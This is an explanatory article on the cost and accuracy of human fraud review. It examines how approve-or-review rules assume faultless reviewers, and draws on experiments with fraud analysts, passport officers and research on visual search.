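# Measuring the cost and effectiveness of human fraud review before a model decides what gets reviewed

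## What does an approve-or-review rule assume about the human reviewer?

In manual fraud review, a person checks a payment or an order for signs of fraud before a business accepts it. Online shops, banks and payment processors use it alongside software. A statistical model estimates how likely each transaction is to be fraudulent, the system decides the clear cases automatically, and analysts review the rest. Because fraud and analysts both cost money, the business needs a rule for choosing which transactions to review. A common rule sends a transaction to review when the expected loss from approving it is greater than the cost of reviewing it.

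The comparison formula is exactly right if the reviewer never makes a mistake. But real reviewers let some fraud through and turn away some honest customers, and the formula has no term for either error.

### From checkout to chargeback

Suppose a shop receives an online order for a $200 pair of headphones. The shop's model gives the order a fraud score, its estimate of the probability that the order is fraudulent, of 5%. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) describes a general rule for using such scores with two thresholds. The system automatically assigns cases below the lower threshold to one class and cases above the upper threshold to the other, and sends the rest to a person. A shop using this rule automatically approves orders that score below the lower threshold, declines those above the upper one, and sends those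 in between, the review band, to a human reviewer. If the thresholds are 2% and 80%, the headphones order falls in the review band.

An analyst now opens the order. She might compare the billing and delivery addresses, check the account's age and purchase history, or phone the customer. She can approve the order, decline it, or escalate it, which usually means handing it to a senior colleague or holding it until the customer proves who they are. Someone still has to approve or decline an escalated order, but later and at greater expense.

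If she approves the order, the headphones ship. If the order is fraudulent, the real cardholder will eventually notice the payment and dispute it, and the bank that issued the card will reverse it, which is called a chargeback. The Merchant Risk Council's *2026 Global eCommerce Payments & Fraud Report* (2026), a survey by a trade body for merchants' payment and fraud staff, has a similar definition: a reversal by the issuer when a cardholder claims fraudulent activity. Chargebacks are the usual evidence that a reviewer missed something, but they arrive late. If she declines the order, no payment goes through, so there can be no chargeback, and the shop's records don't show whether she stopped a thief or turned away an honest customer.

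### The four things that can happen in a review

The model and the reviewer need separate measures of performance. A model's scores are calibrated when they match observed frequencies, so about 5% of the orders scored 5% turn out to be fraud. Calibration applies to groups of orders and guarantees nothing about a single order, such as the headphones.

The reviewer example below uses invented counts for 1,000 orders from the review band. It assumes we know whether each order is fraudulent.

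| | Reviewer declines | Reviewer approves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent orders | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Legitimate orders | 38 | 912 | 950 |
| Total | 78 | 922 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of fraud among the cases the reviewer sees, here 50 in 1,000, or 5%. The detection rate, which medical and statistical writers call sensitivity or the true positive rate, is the share of those fraudulent cases that she stops, here 40 of 50, or 80%. The false-decline rate is the share of legitimate cases that she rejects, here 38 of 950, or 4%. Because legitimate cases outnumber fraudulent ones nineteen to one in this queue, even a 4% false-decline rate means that nearly half of the 78 cases she rejected were legitimate.

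### The rule in one line

Write *p* for the probability that an order is fraudulent, *L* for the loss if a fraudulent order goes through, and *c* for the cost of one review. Approving an order costs *L* with probability *p* and nothing otherwise, so the expected cost of approving is *pL*. Reviewing costs *c*. The simple approve-or-review rule sends the order to a person when

*pL* > *c*, which is the same as *p* > *c*/*L*.

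With a loss of $200 and a review cost of $4, the two options cost the same at a probability of 4/200, or 2%, which is the break-even probability. The headphones, at 5%, have an expected loss of $10, so a $4 review seems worthwhile. At a score of 1%, the expected loss would be $2, less than the cost of the review. The break-even probability also depends on the size of the order, and for the same $4 review it is 20% on a $20 order and 0.4% on a $1,000 order.

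Laid out as a table of costs, the rule looks like this:

| | Order is fraudulent | Order is legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Approve without review | *L* | 0 |
| Review | *c* | *c* |

The bottom row assumes a perfect reviewer. A fraudulent order costs $200 if the shop approves it unseen but only $4 if somebody reviews it, which is correct only if the reviewer stops every fraud. An honest order also costs $4 if it is reviewed, which is correct only if the customer always gets the headphones. In terms of the earlier table, the rule assumes a detection rate of 100% and a false-decline rate of zero.

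### Where the rule came from

The approve-or-review rule has an earlier counterpart in character recognition. *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions* (Chow, 1957) treats the machine reading of worn or badly printed characters as a problem of minimising expected risk, with the option of refusing to name a character. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) gives the optimal rule for using that option, which is to reject a character when the machine's chance of misreading it exceeds a threshold set by the relative costs of an error and a rejection. That threshold corresponds to the ratio *c*/*L* in fraud review. Chow's trade-off is between the machine's error rate and its reject rate, so it doesn't count the mistakes of a clerk who later reads the rejected characters.

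*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) recommends choosing the decision with the lowest expected cost, calculated from the estimated probability of each outcome and the cost of each combination of decision and outcome. Under this rule, refusing a large card payment can be rational even when the payment is most likely legitimate. The paper's card example has no investigator, so the only choices are to approve or refuse. Refusing a legitimate payment costs $20 because it annoys the customer, and refusing a fraudulent one gains $20 because it may prevent further fraud. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. For a $200 payment, refusing is therefore the better choice when the probability of fraud is above about 9.8%.

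Adding a reviewer who makes no mistakes and costs $4 per review changes the thresholds in Elkan's example. Without review, the shop does best to approve payments with a fraud probability below 9.8% and refuse those above it. With the reviewer, it is best off approving only below about 1.8%, refusing only above about 83%, and sending everything in between to review. The 2% profit on honest sales doesn't affect the lower threshold, because the reviewer approves every honest payment and the shop earns that profit either way. If the reviewer sometimes turned honest customers away, the profit would affect that threshold.

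*Cost Sensitive Credit Card Fraud Detection using Bayes Minimum Risk*, by Correa Bahnsen, Stojanovic and colleagues (2013), gives a version of the rule for fraud. Earlier work by Hand and colleagues had set the cost of every missed fraud at one hundred times the administrative cost of an alert, so the break-even probability was 1% for every payment. Correa Bahnsen and colleagues replaced that fixed figure with the transaction amount because real frauds range from a few euros to thousands. The administrative cost of an alert covers analysing the transaction and contacting the cardholder, and is the same whether the payment is fraudulent or honest. Their decision condition reduces to the rule above, with the transaction amount as *L* and the administrative cost as *c*. They set *c* at €2.50 and checked their results with values from €1 to €5.

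Elkan's example includes a $20 cost for annoying a legitimate customer. The 2013 paper's matrix leaves this out, so a false alarm costs only €2.50. That is reasonable if an alert only prompts an investigation and the investigation always reaches the right answer. But if some investigations end with a legitimate payment being refused, the omission is a mistake, because the matrix has no cell for that outcome.

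Correa Bahnsen and colleagues used a European card processor's records from 2012. A payment counted as fraud if the company's risk team had detected it, or if a cardholder had reported it and an internal investigation had then confirmed it. Because the labels depended partly on human investigators' judgments, comparing a model's predictions with them can show how good the model is, but it is a poor way to discover the investigators' mistakes.

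The same experiments show how much the rule depends on calibration, the assumption that people usually check. Fraud made up about 0.47% of the 750,000 payments the researchers selected. To help their models learn, they trained some of them on a sample that was half fraud, which inflated the scores. The cost rule did badly when they applied it to the raw scores of a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees). After they corrected the scores for the true fraud rate, the same model gave the lowest cost of any they tried. A formula in Elkan's paper converts a score of 50% from a model trained on half-fraud data to a fraud probability of about 0.47% among the real payments. The average fraud was about €248. For a payment of that size, the raw score implies an expected loss of €124 and the corrected score a little over €1, which is less than the cost of an alert.

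### The perfect reviewer in later work

*Ensemble of Example-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Decision Trees* (2015) reuses the cost matrix unchanged. *Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud* (2020) defines the savings from a fraud model as the total amount of all detected frauds minus the administrative cost of detecting them. Under this definition, a fraud counts as fully recovered once the model flags it, whatever the analyst then does. *A Survey of Online Card Payment Fraud Detection using Data Mining-based Methods* (2020) likewise describes the usual trade-off as one between the likely loss from a missed fraud and the administrative cost of handling a legitimate payment flagged by mistake.

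Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, use the rule to decide when a person should check an answer that may be faulty. They trace it to forecasting, to the "cost-loss" model that Murphy described in a meteorology journal in 1977. They define the key ratio as the cost of review as a fraction of the loss it prevents, which assumes that review does prevent the loss. Their cost table makes the same assumption, since a faulty answer sent for review costs only the review.

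Muric and Minton state their assumption about the reviewer most explicitly. They list fraud detection among the applications of their 2026 framework, which finds the pair of thresholds that makes the best use of a limited number of reviews. The human reviewer, "whom we assume to be perfect", costs one unit per case and produces no false positives or false negatives. They say they chose this deliberately, because reviewer error would have obscured the interaction they wanted to study between thresholds, score distributions and review budgets. That is a fair reason for a theoretical paper. They say that extending the framework to imperfect reviewers would be straightforward, but leave it to future work.

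The resulting numbers can mislead anyone who reads them as a forecast. Muric and Minton applied their procedure to a real system of their own that decides whether two records describe the same entity. They estimated an F1 score above 0.985 with fewer than 3% of pairs going to a person. (F1 combines the share of true matches that a system finds with the share of its claimed matches that are true; 1 is perfect.) But they had no verified answers for those pairs, so the estimate assumes that the scores are calibrated and the reviewers make no mistakes. They acknowledge this when they call the exercise a demonstration that the procedure runs on real scores. A payments firm that copied the method would get an equally high figure without checking any of its analysts' decisions.

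Their framework also shows that which scores are worth reviewing depends on the objective. If the only aim is to be right as often as possible, a review is worth most at a score of 50%, where the model is least sure. If the aim is to minimize costs in dollars, with a $200 loss and a $4 review, the review band begins at a score of 2%, where 49 out of 50 orders are honest.

### Four assumptions behind a fixed price

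A single number *c* for the cost of a review stands in for four separate claims about the person doing it.

1. The reviewer finds all the fraud. Every fraudulent order that enters the band stops there, including the ones that a skilled thief has made to look ordinary.

2. The reviewer rejects no honest customer. The shop never loses a sale, or a customer's later business, because an analyst was suspicious of a gift sent to a new address.

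3. The review has no side effects. The order does not wait so long that the buyer cancels, and nobody minds the phone call. Correa Bahnsen and colleagues include the work of contacting the cardholder in their administrative cost, but not the cardholder's reaction. Side effects can also be good ones, as with Elkan's $20 for a refused fraud that heads off the next.

4. The reviewer performs the same at any volume. Muric and Minton cap the number of cases that people may review, but under the cap the last case of the day gets the same faultless attention as the first. The simple rule lacks even the cap. If fraud losses rise or reviews get cheaper, the break-even probability falls, more orders enter the band, and the rule treats the larger queue as if the same perfect person were still working through it.

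How much harm these assumptions do depends on how far an order's fraud probability is above the break-even point. At a probability of 30%, the expected loss on the headphones is $60, and an analyst who caught only half of such frauds would still save $30 for a $4 review, so long as she did not drive off many honest buyers. At exactly 2%, the break-even point, a perfect reviewer saves $4 and costs $4, so any missed fraud or lost customer turns the review into a net loss. With a fallible reviewer, the true break-even probability must therefore be above *c*/*L*. Many orders are likely to be at the low end of the band, since most customers are honest and most scores are low.

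### How many orders people review

Merchants still send a large share of their orders for human review. The Merchant Risk Council's survey in November and December 2025 had 1,278 respondents in 37 countries, about half of them fraud professionals who answered the questions on fraud. On average, they reported manually screening 21% of their online orders and declining 18% of those. The screened share was 23% a year earlier and 25% the year before that. Some of the latest fall may come from a change in the sample, since the organisers deliberately added European and Latin American merchants and cut the share from North America and the Asia-Pacific region.

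At the average rates, a shop with a million orders a year would review 210,000 orders and decline 37,800. At $4 each, the reviews would cost $840,000.

These are merchants' own estimates. The questionnaire asked "approximately" what percentage of orders the organisation screens, and nobody checked the replies against transaction records. The report's co-sponsors, Visa Acceptance Solutions and Verifi, sell fraud and dispute services. Merchants in the same survey put fraud at 3.5% of the orders they accepted, compared with 0.025% of the 80 million card payments from 2012 that Correa Bahnsen and colleagues started from. Some gap is to be expected between online orders in 2025 and card payments of every kind in 2012, but a difference of more than a hundredfold is another reason to treat the survey's estimates with caution.

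The averages also combine very different review practices. Members of the Merchant Risk Council, most of them large firms, reported screening only 8% of orders by hand and declining 22% of those. Large firms outside the Council reported screening 22% and declining 17% of those. The members' models may send analysts a smaller, more suspicious set of orders, or their analysts may be stricter. The survey included only 69 members, though, so these differences may be due to chance.

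Nor can the 18% show whether the reviewers are any good. The share of reviewed orders that people decline is the fraud they catch plus the honest orders they reject:

share declined = prevalence × detection rate + (1 − prevalence) × false-decline rate.

Many combinations of fraud rate and reviewer accuracy produce an 18% decline rate, so two shops with very different reviewers could give the same answer to the survey. Suppose 18% of the queue at one shop is fraudulent, and perfect reviewers decline exactly those orders. At another shop, only 5% of the queue is fraudulent, and the reviewers catch 60% of the fraud but wrongly reject about 16% of the honest orders. The second shop also declines about 18% of its queue, but it approves two of every five fraudulent orders, and about five of every six customers it declines are honest.

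## How much fraud do human reviewers catch?

Professional fraud analysts caught about half of the fraud in their queue in what appears to be the most realistic published test of their work. Even with the model's score, they also turned away about one honest customer in eight. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) ran the test at Carnegie Mellon University and Feedzai, a company that makes fraud-detection software, and reported it in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*. The researchers mainly wanted to know whether explaining a model's score helps the people who use it, so they had to record how often the analysts were right. The simple approve-or-review rule leaves out that figure.

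### Three analysts and one merchant

The orders were placed with a large online merchant, which the paper doesn't name, from September to November 2019. The merchant's model scored each order from 0 to 1,000. The system approved orders below 500, which made up 82.1% of the total, and declined those above 617, another 3.2%. Analysts reviewed the orders in between, plus some with higher or lower scores that the merchant's own rules selected. About 15% of the orders in the experiment were fraudulent, which matched the actual rate in the review band. The scores were therefore not calibrated probabilities, since scores of 500 to 617 out of 1,000 would then mean a fraud rate of 50% to 62%.

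All three professional analysts available for this work took part. They saw the same information they would see on the job, including the addresses, the items, the buyer's device and location, and the history of the card or account. They could approve, decline or escalate each order. None of them had seen the orders before.

The experiment had seven conditions, with 500 orders in each. In the first, the analysts saw only the order data, and in the second they also saw the model's score. Three more added an explanation of the score from a standard tool (TreeSHAP, TreeInterpreter or LIME), which listed the six features that raised or lowered it most. The last two conditions were placebos. One gave explanations made of randomly chosen features, and the other used irrelevant facts, such as the last two digits of the buyer's IP address.

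| What the analysts saw | Detection rate | False-decline rate | Escalated | Mean time per order | Percent dollar regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order data only | 48.6% | 18.7% | 5.9% | 79 s | 9.5% |
| Data and score | 49.3% | 12.0% | 2.2% | 51 s | 8.9% |
| Data, score, TreeSHAP | 38.4% | 10.6% | 3.2% | 67 s | 9.7% |
| Data, score, TreeInterpreter | 40.5% | 12.1% | 2.8% | 66 s | 10.0% |
| Data, score, LIME | 38.7% | 8.0% | 2.6% | 58 s | 11.6% |
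| Data, score, random explanation | 38.7% | 10.0% | 1.2% | 56 s | 9.0% |
| Data, score, irrelevant explanation | 29.9% | 9.5% | 1.6% | 62 s | 9.7% |

Analysts caught almost the same amount of fraud with the score as without it. With the score, they declined fewer honest customers, escalated less than half as often and worked faster. Most of the time saved came from the drop in escalations, because the researchers added ten minutes for each escalated order. This penalty accounts for about 35 of the 79 seconds per order without the score and 13 of the 51 seconds with it. Excluding this penalty, the score saved analysts only about six seconds an order.

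In a queue of 1,000 such orders, 150 would be fraudulent. Analysts working at the rates in the second arm would stop 74 of those, miss 76, and reject 102 of the 850 honest orders. Their manager might not notice a problem, because the analysts in that arm declined 17% of the orders they saw, close to both the 15% fraud rate and the 18% average in the Merchant Risk Council's survey. But the published rates are consistent with 85 declined orders, 34 of them fraudulent and 51 honest.

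None of the three explanation tools produced a statistically significant change in detection, false declines or regret compared with the score alone. All three slowed the analysts down, and the slowdown was significant for TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter. The detection rate was 9 to 19 percentage points lower in all five arms with explanations, including the placebos, than in the arm with the score alone. Amarasinghe and colleagues draw no conclusions from these gaps, and most of them could easily be due to chance because each arm had only about 75 frauds. A business that plans to add explanations to its analysts' screens should still want a larger test first.

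The analysts' detection rate didn't rise with their confidence. They said they were sure of 12% of their decisions with the order data alone, 24% with the score, and 27% to 36% with the three genuine tools.

### Percent dollar regret

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that were correct, rose from 76.6% to 82.2% when the analysts could see the score. Amarasinghe and colleagues preferred to judge the decisions in money. Their measure, percent dollar regret, is the share of the achievable revenue that the analysts' mistakes lose:

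regret = (0.8 × value of honest orders declined + 3 × value of frauds approved) ÷ (4 × value of all honest orders).

The 4 in the denominator is the sale itself plus future business worth three times as much. Customers came back 2.3 times a year on average, and the researchers wanted to count several years. The 0.8 for a declined honest order has two parts. The researchers assumed a 50% chance that the customer gives up instead of paying another way, which costs 0.5 of the order's value. They also assumed a 10% chance of losing the future business, which costs another 0.3. The 3 for an approved fraud covers the lost goods, the card processor's charges and penalties, and the further fraud that a lax shop attracts. (The paper lists this coefficient as −3, but in the formula it has to be a positive cost.)

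These weights are partly guesswork. The researchers couldn't tell from the merchant's data how often a declined customer finds another way to pay, so they treated both outcomes as equally likely. The 10% and the 3 came from conversations with the analysts.

A missed fraud therefore costs 3.75 times as much as a false decline of the same value, which is why the score barely reduced regret. If every order were worth $100, the 38 frauds missed by analysts who saw the score would have cost $11,400, and the 51 honest orders they declined would have cost $4,080. Analysts who saw only the order data missed about as many frauds, but their false declines would have cost about $6,300. The score reduced only the smaller of the two costs. On these assumptions, regret falls from about 10.3% to 9.1%. In the published figures, which use the real order values, it falls from 9.5% to 8.9%, a difference that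 isn't statistically significant.

Accuracy is also misleading here because approving every order unseen would have been correct 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were in any arm, while catching no fraud. Regret gives a more sensible ranking. If all orders were worth the same, approving everything would produce a regret of about 13.2%, so the analysts who saw the score prevented roughly a third of the loss. This measure leaves out the cost of their time.

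Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the calculation with other weights, including a cost for missed fraud of one to six times the order value. No combination produced a significant difference in regret between the arms. Another merchant would still need its own weights, since a shop whose customers rarely return loses much less future business when it declines a customer.

### An earlier test of the same analysts

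A similar experiment a year earlier, with the same three analysts and the same merchant's orders, had the opposite result. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) found that the analysts were most accurate, at 62%, when they saw only the order data. Their accuracy fell to 51%, about the same as tossing a coin, when they also saw the score, and rose to between 57% and 60% when explanations were added. A merchant relying on this study might hide the score from its analysts, even though the 2022 study supports showing it.

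The two experiments differed in several ways. In 2021 the researchers chose the orders so that about half were fraudulent, and the analysts could only approve or decline them. The arms were smaller, with 200 orders in each of the first two and 300 for each explanation tool. The researchers also judged the analysts mainly by accuracy and speed, and did not account for the value of an order or the cost of each kind of mistake.

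Part of the drop in accuracy came from an uneven split of the orders. The published rates are consistent with 92 frauds among 200 orders in the data-only arm and 104 among 196 in the arm with the score. Because the analysts approved most orders, a higher share of fraud lowered their accuracy. With an equal share of fraud in both arms, the drop would have been about seven percentage points instead of eleven. The evidence for any drop was also fairly weak. The reported p-value was 0.08, which counted as significant only under the paper's threshold of 0.10.

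The next table recalculates accuracy for both experiments at each fraud rate, keeping the analysts' detection and false-decline rates as published.

| | Detection rate | False-decline rate | Accuracy if 50% is fraud | Accuracy if 15% is fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jesus and colleagues, data only | 35.9% | 15.7% | 60% | 77% |
| Jesus and colleagues, with score | 25.0% | 19.6% | 53% | 72% |
| Amarasinghe and colleagues, data only | 48.6% | 18.7% | 65% | 76% |
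| Amarasinghe and colleagues, with score | 49.3% | 12.0% | 69% | 82% |

The fraud rate changes every accuracy figure but reverses neither result. In every column, analysts were less accurate with the score in the first experiment and more accurate with it in the second. The analysts must therefore have behaved differently in the two experiments. When they could see the score, they caught 25% of the fraud in one and 49% in the other, a gap too large to attribute to chance in the sampling of orders.

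Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that analysts who are used to a low fraud rate may do badly when half of the orders are fraudulent. That is plausible, but they changed the fraud rate, the analysts' options and the number of orders all at once, so the comparison can't isolate a cause. The option to escalate explains little of the gap. In the 2022 arm with the score, only about 3 of the 37 frauds counted as caught were escalated, which accounts for four percentage points of the detection rate.

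A test of an organization's own reviewers should use the fraud rate of their real queue, give them the same choices they have at work, and weight each mistake by its cost. A detection rate measured under other conditions may be wrong by a factor of two, even for the same reviewers.

### How firm is "about half"?

With 75 frauds in an arm, the detection rate has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, so the true rate behind an observed 49% could be anywhere from 38% to 61%. Detection rates were almost identical with and without the score, but the difference between them is even less certain. The data are compatible with the score raising detection by about 17 points or lowering it by about 15. The result therefore doesn't show that scores have no effect on how much fraud people catch.

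That range accounts for chance in which orders the analysts saw, but not in which analysts took part, and three are too few to show much about how analysts vary. These three differed in speed, though not significantly in regret.

The sequence of the arms is a more awkward problem. The analysts did the data-only arm first, then the arm with the score, then all the arms with explanations, so any effect of practice or boredom is mixed up with the effect of the new information. The analysts became more lenient as the experiment went on, approving 72% of orders in the first arm, 81% in the second and about 86% in the two placebo arms, which came last. This drift may explain some of the fall in false declines that the researchers credit to the score.

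The assumption about escalated orders matters less. The researchers counted every escalated order as correctly decided, because senior analysts investigate further and often contact the customer. If the senior analysts had got every one wrong, the detection rate in the arm with the score would fall from 49% to 45%, and the false-decline rate would rise from 12% to about 14%. With order data alone, where escalation was more common, the false-decline rate could rise from 19% to about 25%.

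Neither paper explains how the merchant determined which orders were fraudulent. If some labels were based on the first reviewer's judgment, as some were in Correa Bahnsen and colleagues' card data, the experiments partly measured whether one analyst agreed with another.

The experiment also differed from daily work, and it is hard to say which way this pushed the results. One analyst found it much less stressful than reviewing live orders because there were far fewer orders. At work, though, analysts sometimes learn which decisions they got wrong, and in the experiment they didn't. The orders also date from 2019, and both fraud and fraud models have changed since then.

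The two experiments aren't independent, since they involved the same merchant, software company and three analysts. A business with no measurements of its own could reasonably plan for a detection rate between 25% and 60%, but has no good reason to plan for 100%.

### People who check faces

Better evidence exists for a related task, checking whether a person matches the photo on an identity document. *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) tested 30 officers at the Sydney passport office. Officers had ten seconds to decide whether a photo on a laptop showed the student volunteer standing at their desk. They accepted 14% of the wrong photos and rejected 6% of the right ones. In fraud-review terms, that is a detection rate of 86% and a false-decline rate of 6%.

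The test was easier than real work in some ways. The photos were only a few days old, and the researchers had to pick each impostor's photo from a group of 17 students of the same sex, whereas a real impostor can look for a document whose owner resembles him.

In a second test, 27 officers and 38 students compared recent photos with older ones or with official identity photos. Together they spotted 89% of the mismatches but wrongly rejected 29% of the genuine pairs. The officers took much longer than the students and were no better overall. On a standard face-matching test, the officers scored 79%, against a norm of 81% for the general population.

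The officers had been in the job for more than eight years on average, but length of service didn't predict accuracy in any of the tests. Some officers scored 100%, while a significant proportion scored below 70%. If fraud analysts vary as much, the average accuracy of a three-person team depends heavily on who is on it.

When face-recognition software is used to check passport applications, it searches a database and lists possible matches, and a passport officer decides whether any of them is the applicant. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* reports mistakes on about half of these lists. The trained officers, who checked an average of 60 lists a day, were no more accurate than untrained students.

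The most recent and by far the largest study is *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition algorithm* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026), which tested 801 volunteers with no training in the task. Each volunteer saw nine pairs of photos of different people that a commercial face-recognition program had scored as similar enough to match, and three pairs that showed the same person. The volunteers wrongly accepted 8.5% of the false matches at the program's loosest setting and 21% at its strictest. They recognised only 67% of the genuine pairs, perhaps partly because three-quarters of the pairs they saw were false.

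A stricter matching program makes fewer false matches, but the remaining ones are closer lookalikes and so harder for a person to spot. Error rates also varied nearly twofold between four programs of similar accuracy. In fraud review, installing a better model could similarly change the mix of cases analysts see, so the detection rate measured under the old model may no longer hold.

The face-matching results are relevant to fraud review because they show that trained, experienced staff can make many mistakes at a task they do every day, and that experience alone doesn't fix this. But the figures can't be used as a fraud analyst's detection rate, because comparing two faces is a different job from assessing an order, and at least half of the cases in the tests with published detection rates were impostors.

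### The public record since 2022

A limited search found no newer measurement of how much fraud human reviewers catch in payments, account opening or money-laundering alerts. The search covered few research papers from 2025 and 2026 and no industry surveys, so such figures may exist, and payment firms may have unpublished ones. But recent papers that needed a figure for reviewer accuracy did not have a measured one.

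*PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) simulates Pix, Brazil's instant payment system. A Pix transfer is final within seconds, so a bank that wants a person to review a suspicious one must first hold it, for at most 30 minutes by day or an hour at night. *PixSim* takes many of its settings from central bank data and records the rest as assumptions, including how accurate the analysts are and how long they take over a review.

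*When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) gives a formula for what a firm gains or loses when it stops sending every case to a person. Readers must choose the reviewers' detection rate themselves. Suppose the automated system approves $10,000 of fraud. Automation has cost the firm $10,000 if reviewers would have caught all of it, but only $5,000 if they would have caught half. The formula leaves out the honest customers whom reviewers would have turned away, so it makes human review look better than it is.

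Other recent papers involve analysts but don't measure how much fraud they catch. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a system for finding money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to move stolen money. The share of its alerts that proved justified rose from 61% to 89%, while the number of alerts rose from 211 to 302 a month. Analysts waste less time as a result, but these figures don't show how many mules they wrongly clear. If the analysts' own verdicts decide which alerts were justified, a mule they clear by mistake is counted as a false alarm.

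In *Co-Investigator AI* (2025), six experienced money-laundering investigators graded reports drafted by an AI system. They rated the drafts 70% complete and put the time saved at 61%, but their own work was not graded. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (2026), a review of research on language models in this field, notes that one money-laundering study described its model's output as analyst-style without reporting any comparison with human analysts.

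Researchers who need many human decisions on fraud cases have simulated them. *FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023), also from Feedzai, presents a dataset of decisions by 50 synthetic fraud analysts on synthetic applications to open a bank account. A program generated the applications from a real bank's anonymised records. To produce an analyst's decision, the researchers start from the correct answer and flip it with a probability calculated from the application's details and, optionally, the model's score. Some of the synthetic analysts depend heavily on the score, and others are more likely to wrongly reject older applicants.

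The dataset is useful for comparing ways of assigning cases to reviewers, but it doesn't measure how much fraud people catch, because its creators set the synthetic analysts' error rates themselves. They say that synthetic analysts can't replace real ones and that researchers should prefer real decisions where they can get them. They knew of only two public datasets with enough decisions by identifiable people for this kind of research, one of chest X-rays and one of offensive tweets.

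## Why do reviewers miss fraud?

A reviewer can miss fraud for two reasons. The evidence may look much the same for a thief as for an honest customer, in which case the reviewer needs better evidence or more skill in reading it. Or the evidence may point to fraud, but less strongly than the reviewer requires before declining an order. She could then catch more fraud with the same information by requiring less proof, but she would also decline more honest customers.

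### Discrimination and the bar for declining

Psychologists separate these two causes with signal detection theory. Suppose the analyst's suspicion of each order can be expressed as a number. Honest orders average 0, fraudulent orders average more, and both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The distance between the two averages, written *d′* ("d prime"), measures her discrimination, which is how well she can tell fraudulent orders from honest ones with the information she has. She declines any order that raises her suspicion above a certain level, called the criterion.

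Both quantities follow from her two rates. If *z* converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, then

*d′* = *z*(detection rate) − *z*(false-decline rate).

An analyst with a *d′* of 2 who sets the bar at 1, halfway between the averages, catches 84% of the fraud and wrongly declines 16% of the honest orders. If she raises the bar by 0.75, her ability to tell fraud from honest orders stays the same, but she catches 60% of the fraud and wrongly declines 4% of the honest orders.

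The best threshold for declining an order depends on how common fraud is and what each mistake costs. The next table applies the cost weights of Amarasinghe and colleagues to 1,000 orders of $100 each, so a missed fraud costs $300 and a declined legitimate order costs $80.

| | Bar at 1 | Bar at 1.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 84% | 60% |
| False-decline rate | 16% | 4% |
| Cost of mistakes if 5% of orders are fraudulent | $14,400 | $9,100 |
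| Cost of mistakes if 15% of orders are fraudulent | $17,900 | $20,800 |

The analyst does better with the higher bar in the queue with 5% fraud, even though she misses two frauds in five, but the same bar is too high in the queue with 15% fraud. So a low detection rate alone doesn't show that an analyst is too lenient.

### When the evidence is ambiguous

The analysts in the 2022 Feedzai experiment had a *d′* of about 1.2 when they saw the model's score and about 0.9 when they didn't. With a *d′* of 1.2, catching 84% of the fraud would have meant declining about 42% of the honest customers. Telling the analysts to be more suspicious would mostly have replaced losses from missed fraud with losses from declining honest customers.

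Training can teach analysts to read evidence better, but it takes better data to supply facts that are missing from their screens. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (Tax, de Vries and colleagues, 2021) is a research agenda from staff at the travel site Booking.com. They point out that fraudsters often make repeated attempts, for instance from the same IP address. An order that looks ordinary alone may look suspicious beside four others from that address. They argue that investigating such cases together gives analysts better evidence and lets them act on more cases in the same time. Their argument rests on industry experience, so a firm would need its own trial to learn how much grouping cases raises detection.

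Explaining the model's score is less promising because it adds no new facts about the order. Tax and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that found no strong evidence that explanations made fraud investigators faster or more accurate.

The detection rate can change with the mix of cases, even if the analysts are no better or worse at finding fraud. If a firm widens its review band to include more obvious frauds, the rate will rise, but the analysts will still miss the same difficult ones. A better model can lower the rate by handling the easy cases automatically, which leaves analysts with the harder ones.

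### Why people miss rare things

People are more likely to miss something they are looking for when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to search for a target in cluttered pictures, somewhat like baggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

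At least some of those misses may have happened because people pressed the wrong key. Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, repeated the experiment two years later with 20 young adults, who each searched 1,400 pictures for a tool. Half the volunteers could press a key to reverse their previous answer.

| Share of pictures with a tool | Missed, no corrections allowed | Missed, corrections allowed |
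|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

When volunteers could correct their answers, the remaining differences were no longer statistically significant. They had got into the habit of pressing "no tool", taking less than three seconds a picture on average, and often realised their mistake just after pressing the key.

Slips of this kind don't explain the misses in identity checks. In studies of these checks, letting people reconsider their answers had little effect. Papesh and Goldinger (2014), in *Infrequent identity mismatches are frequently undetected*, asked people to decide whether a face matched the photo on an identity card, with no time limit. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* summarises their result as a miss rate of 25% when half of the pairs were mismatches and nearly 50% when 10% were. Davis, Dray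 and colleagues (2021), in *Low prevalence match and mismatch detection in simultaneous face matching*, summarise it as a rise from 20% to 45%. In both summaries, the miss rate roughly doubled when mismatches were rare.

The usual explanation is that people who expect few mismatches need more evidence before they call a pair a mismatch. Weatherford, Erickson and colleagues (2020), in *You shall not pass*, varied the share of mismatches between 20% and 80% in a test of 91 students. Discrimination (*d′*) hardly changed, but the students accepted pairs as genuine more readily when mismatches were rare. In two further experiments, the photos in a matching pair were taken at least six months or a year apart, so genuine holders looked less like their own cards. The prevalence effect was larger in these experiments, and discrimination also suffered.

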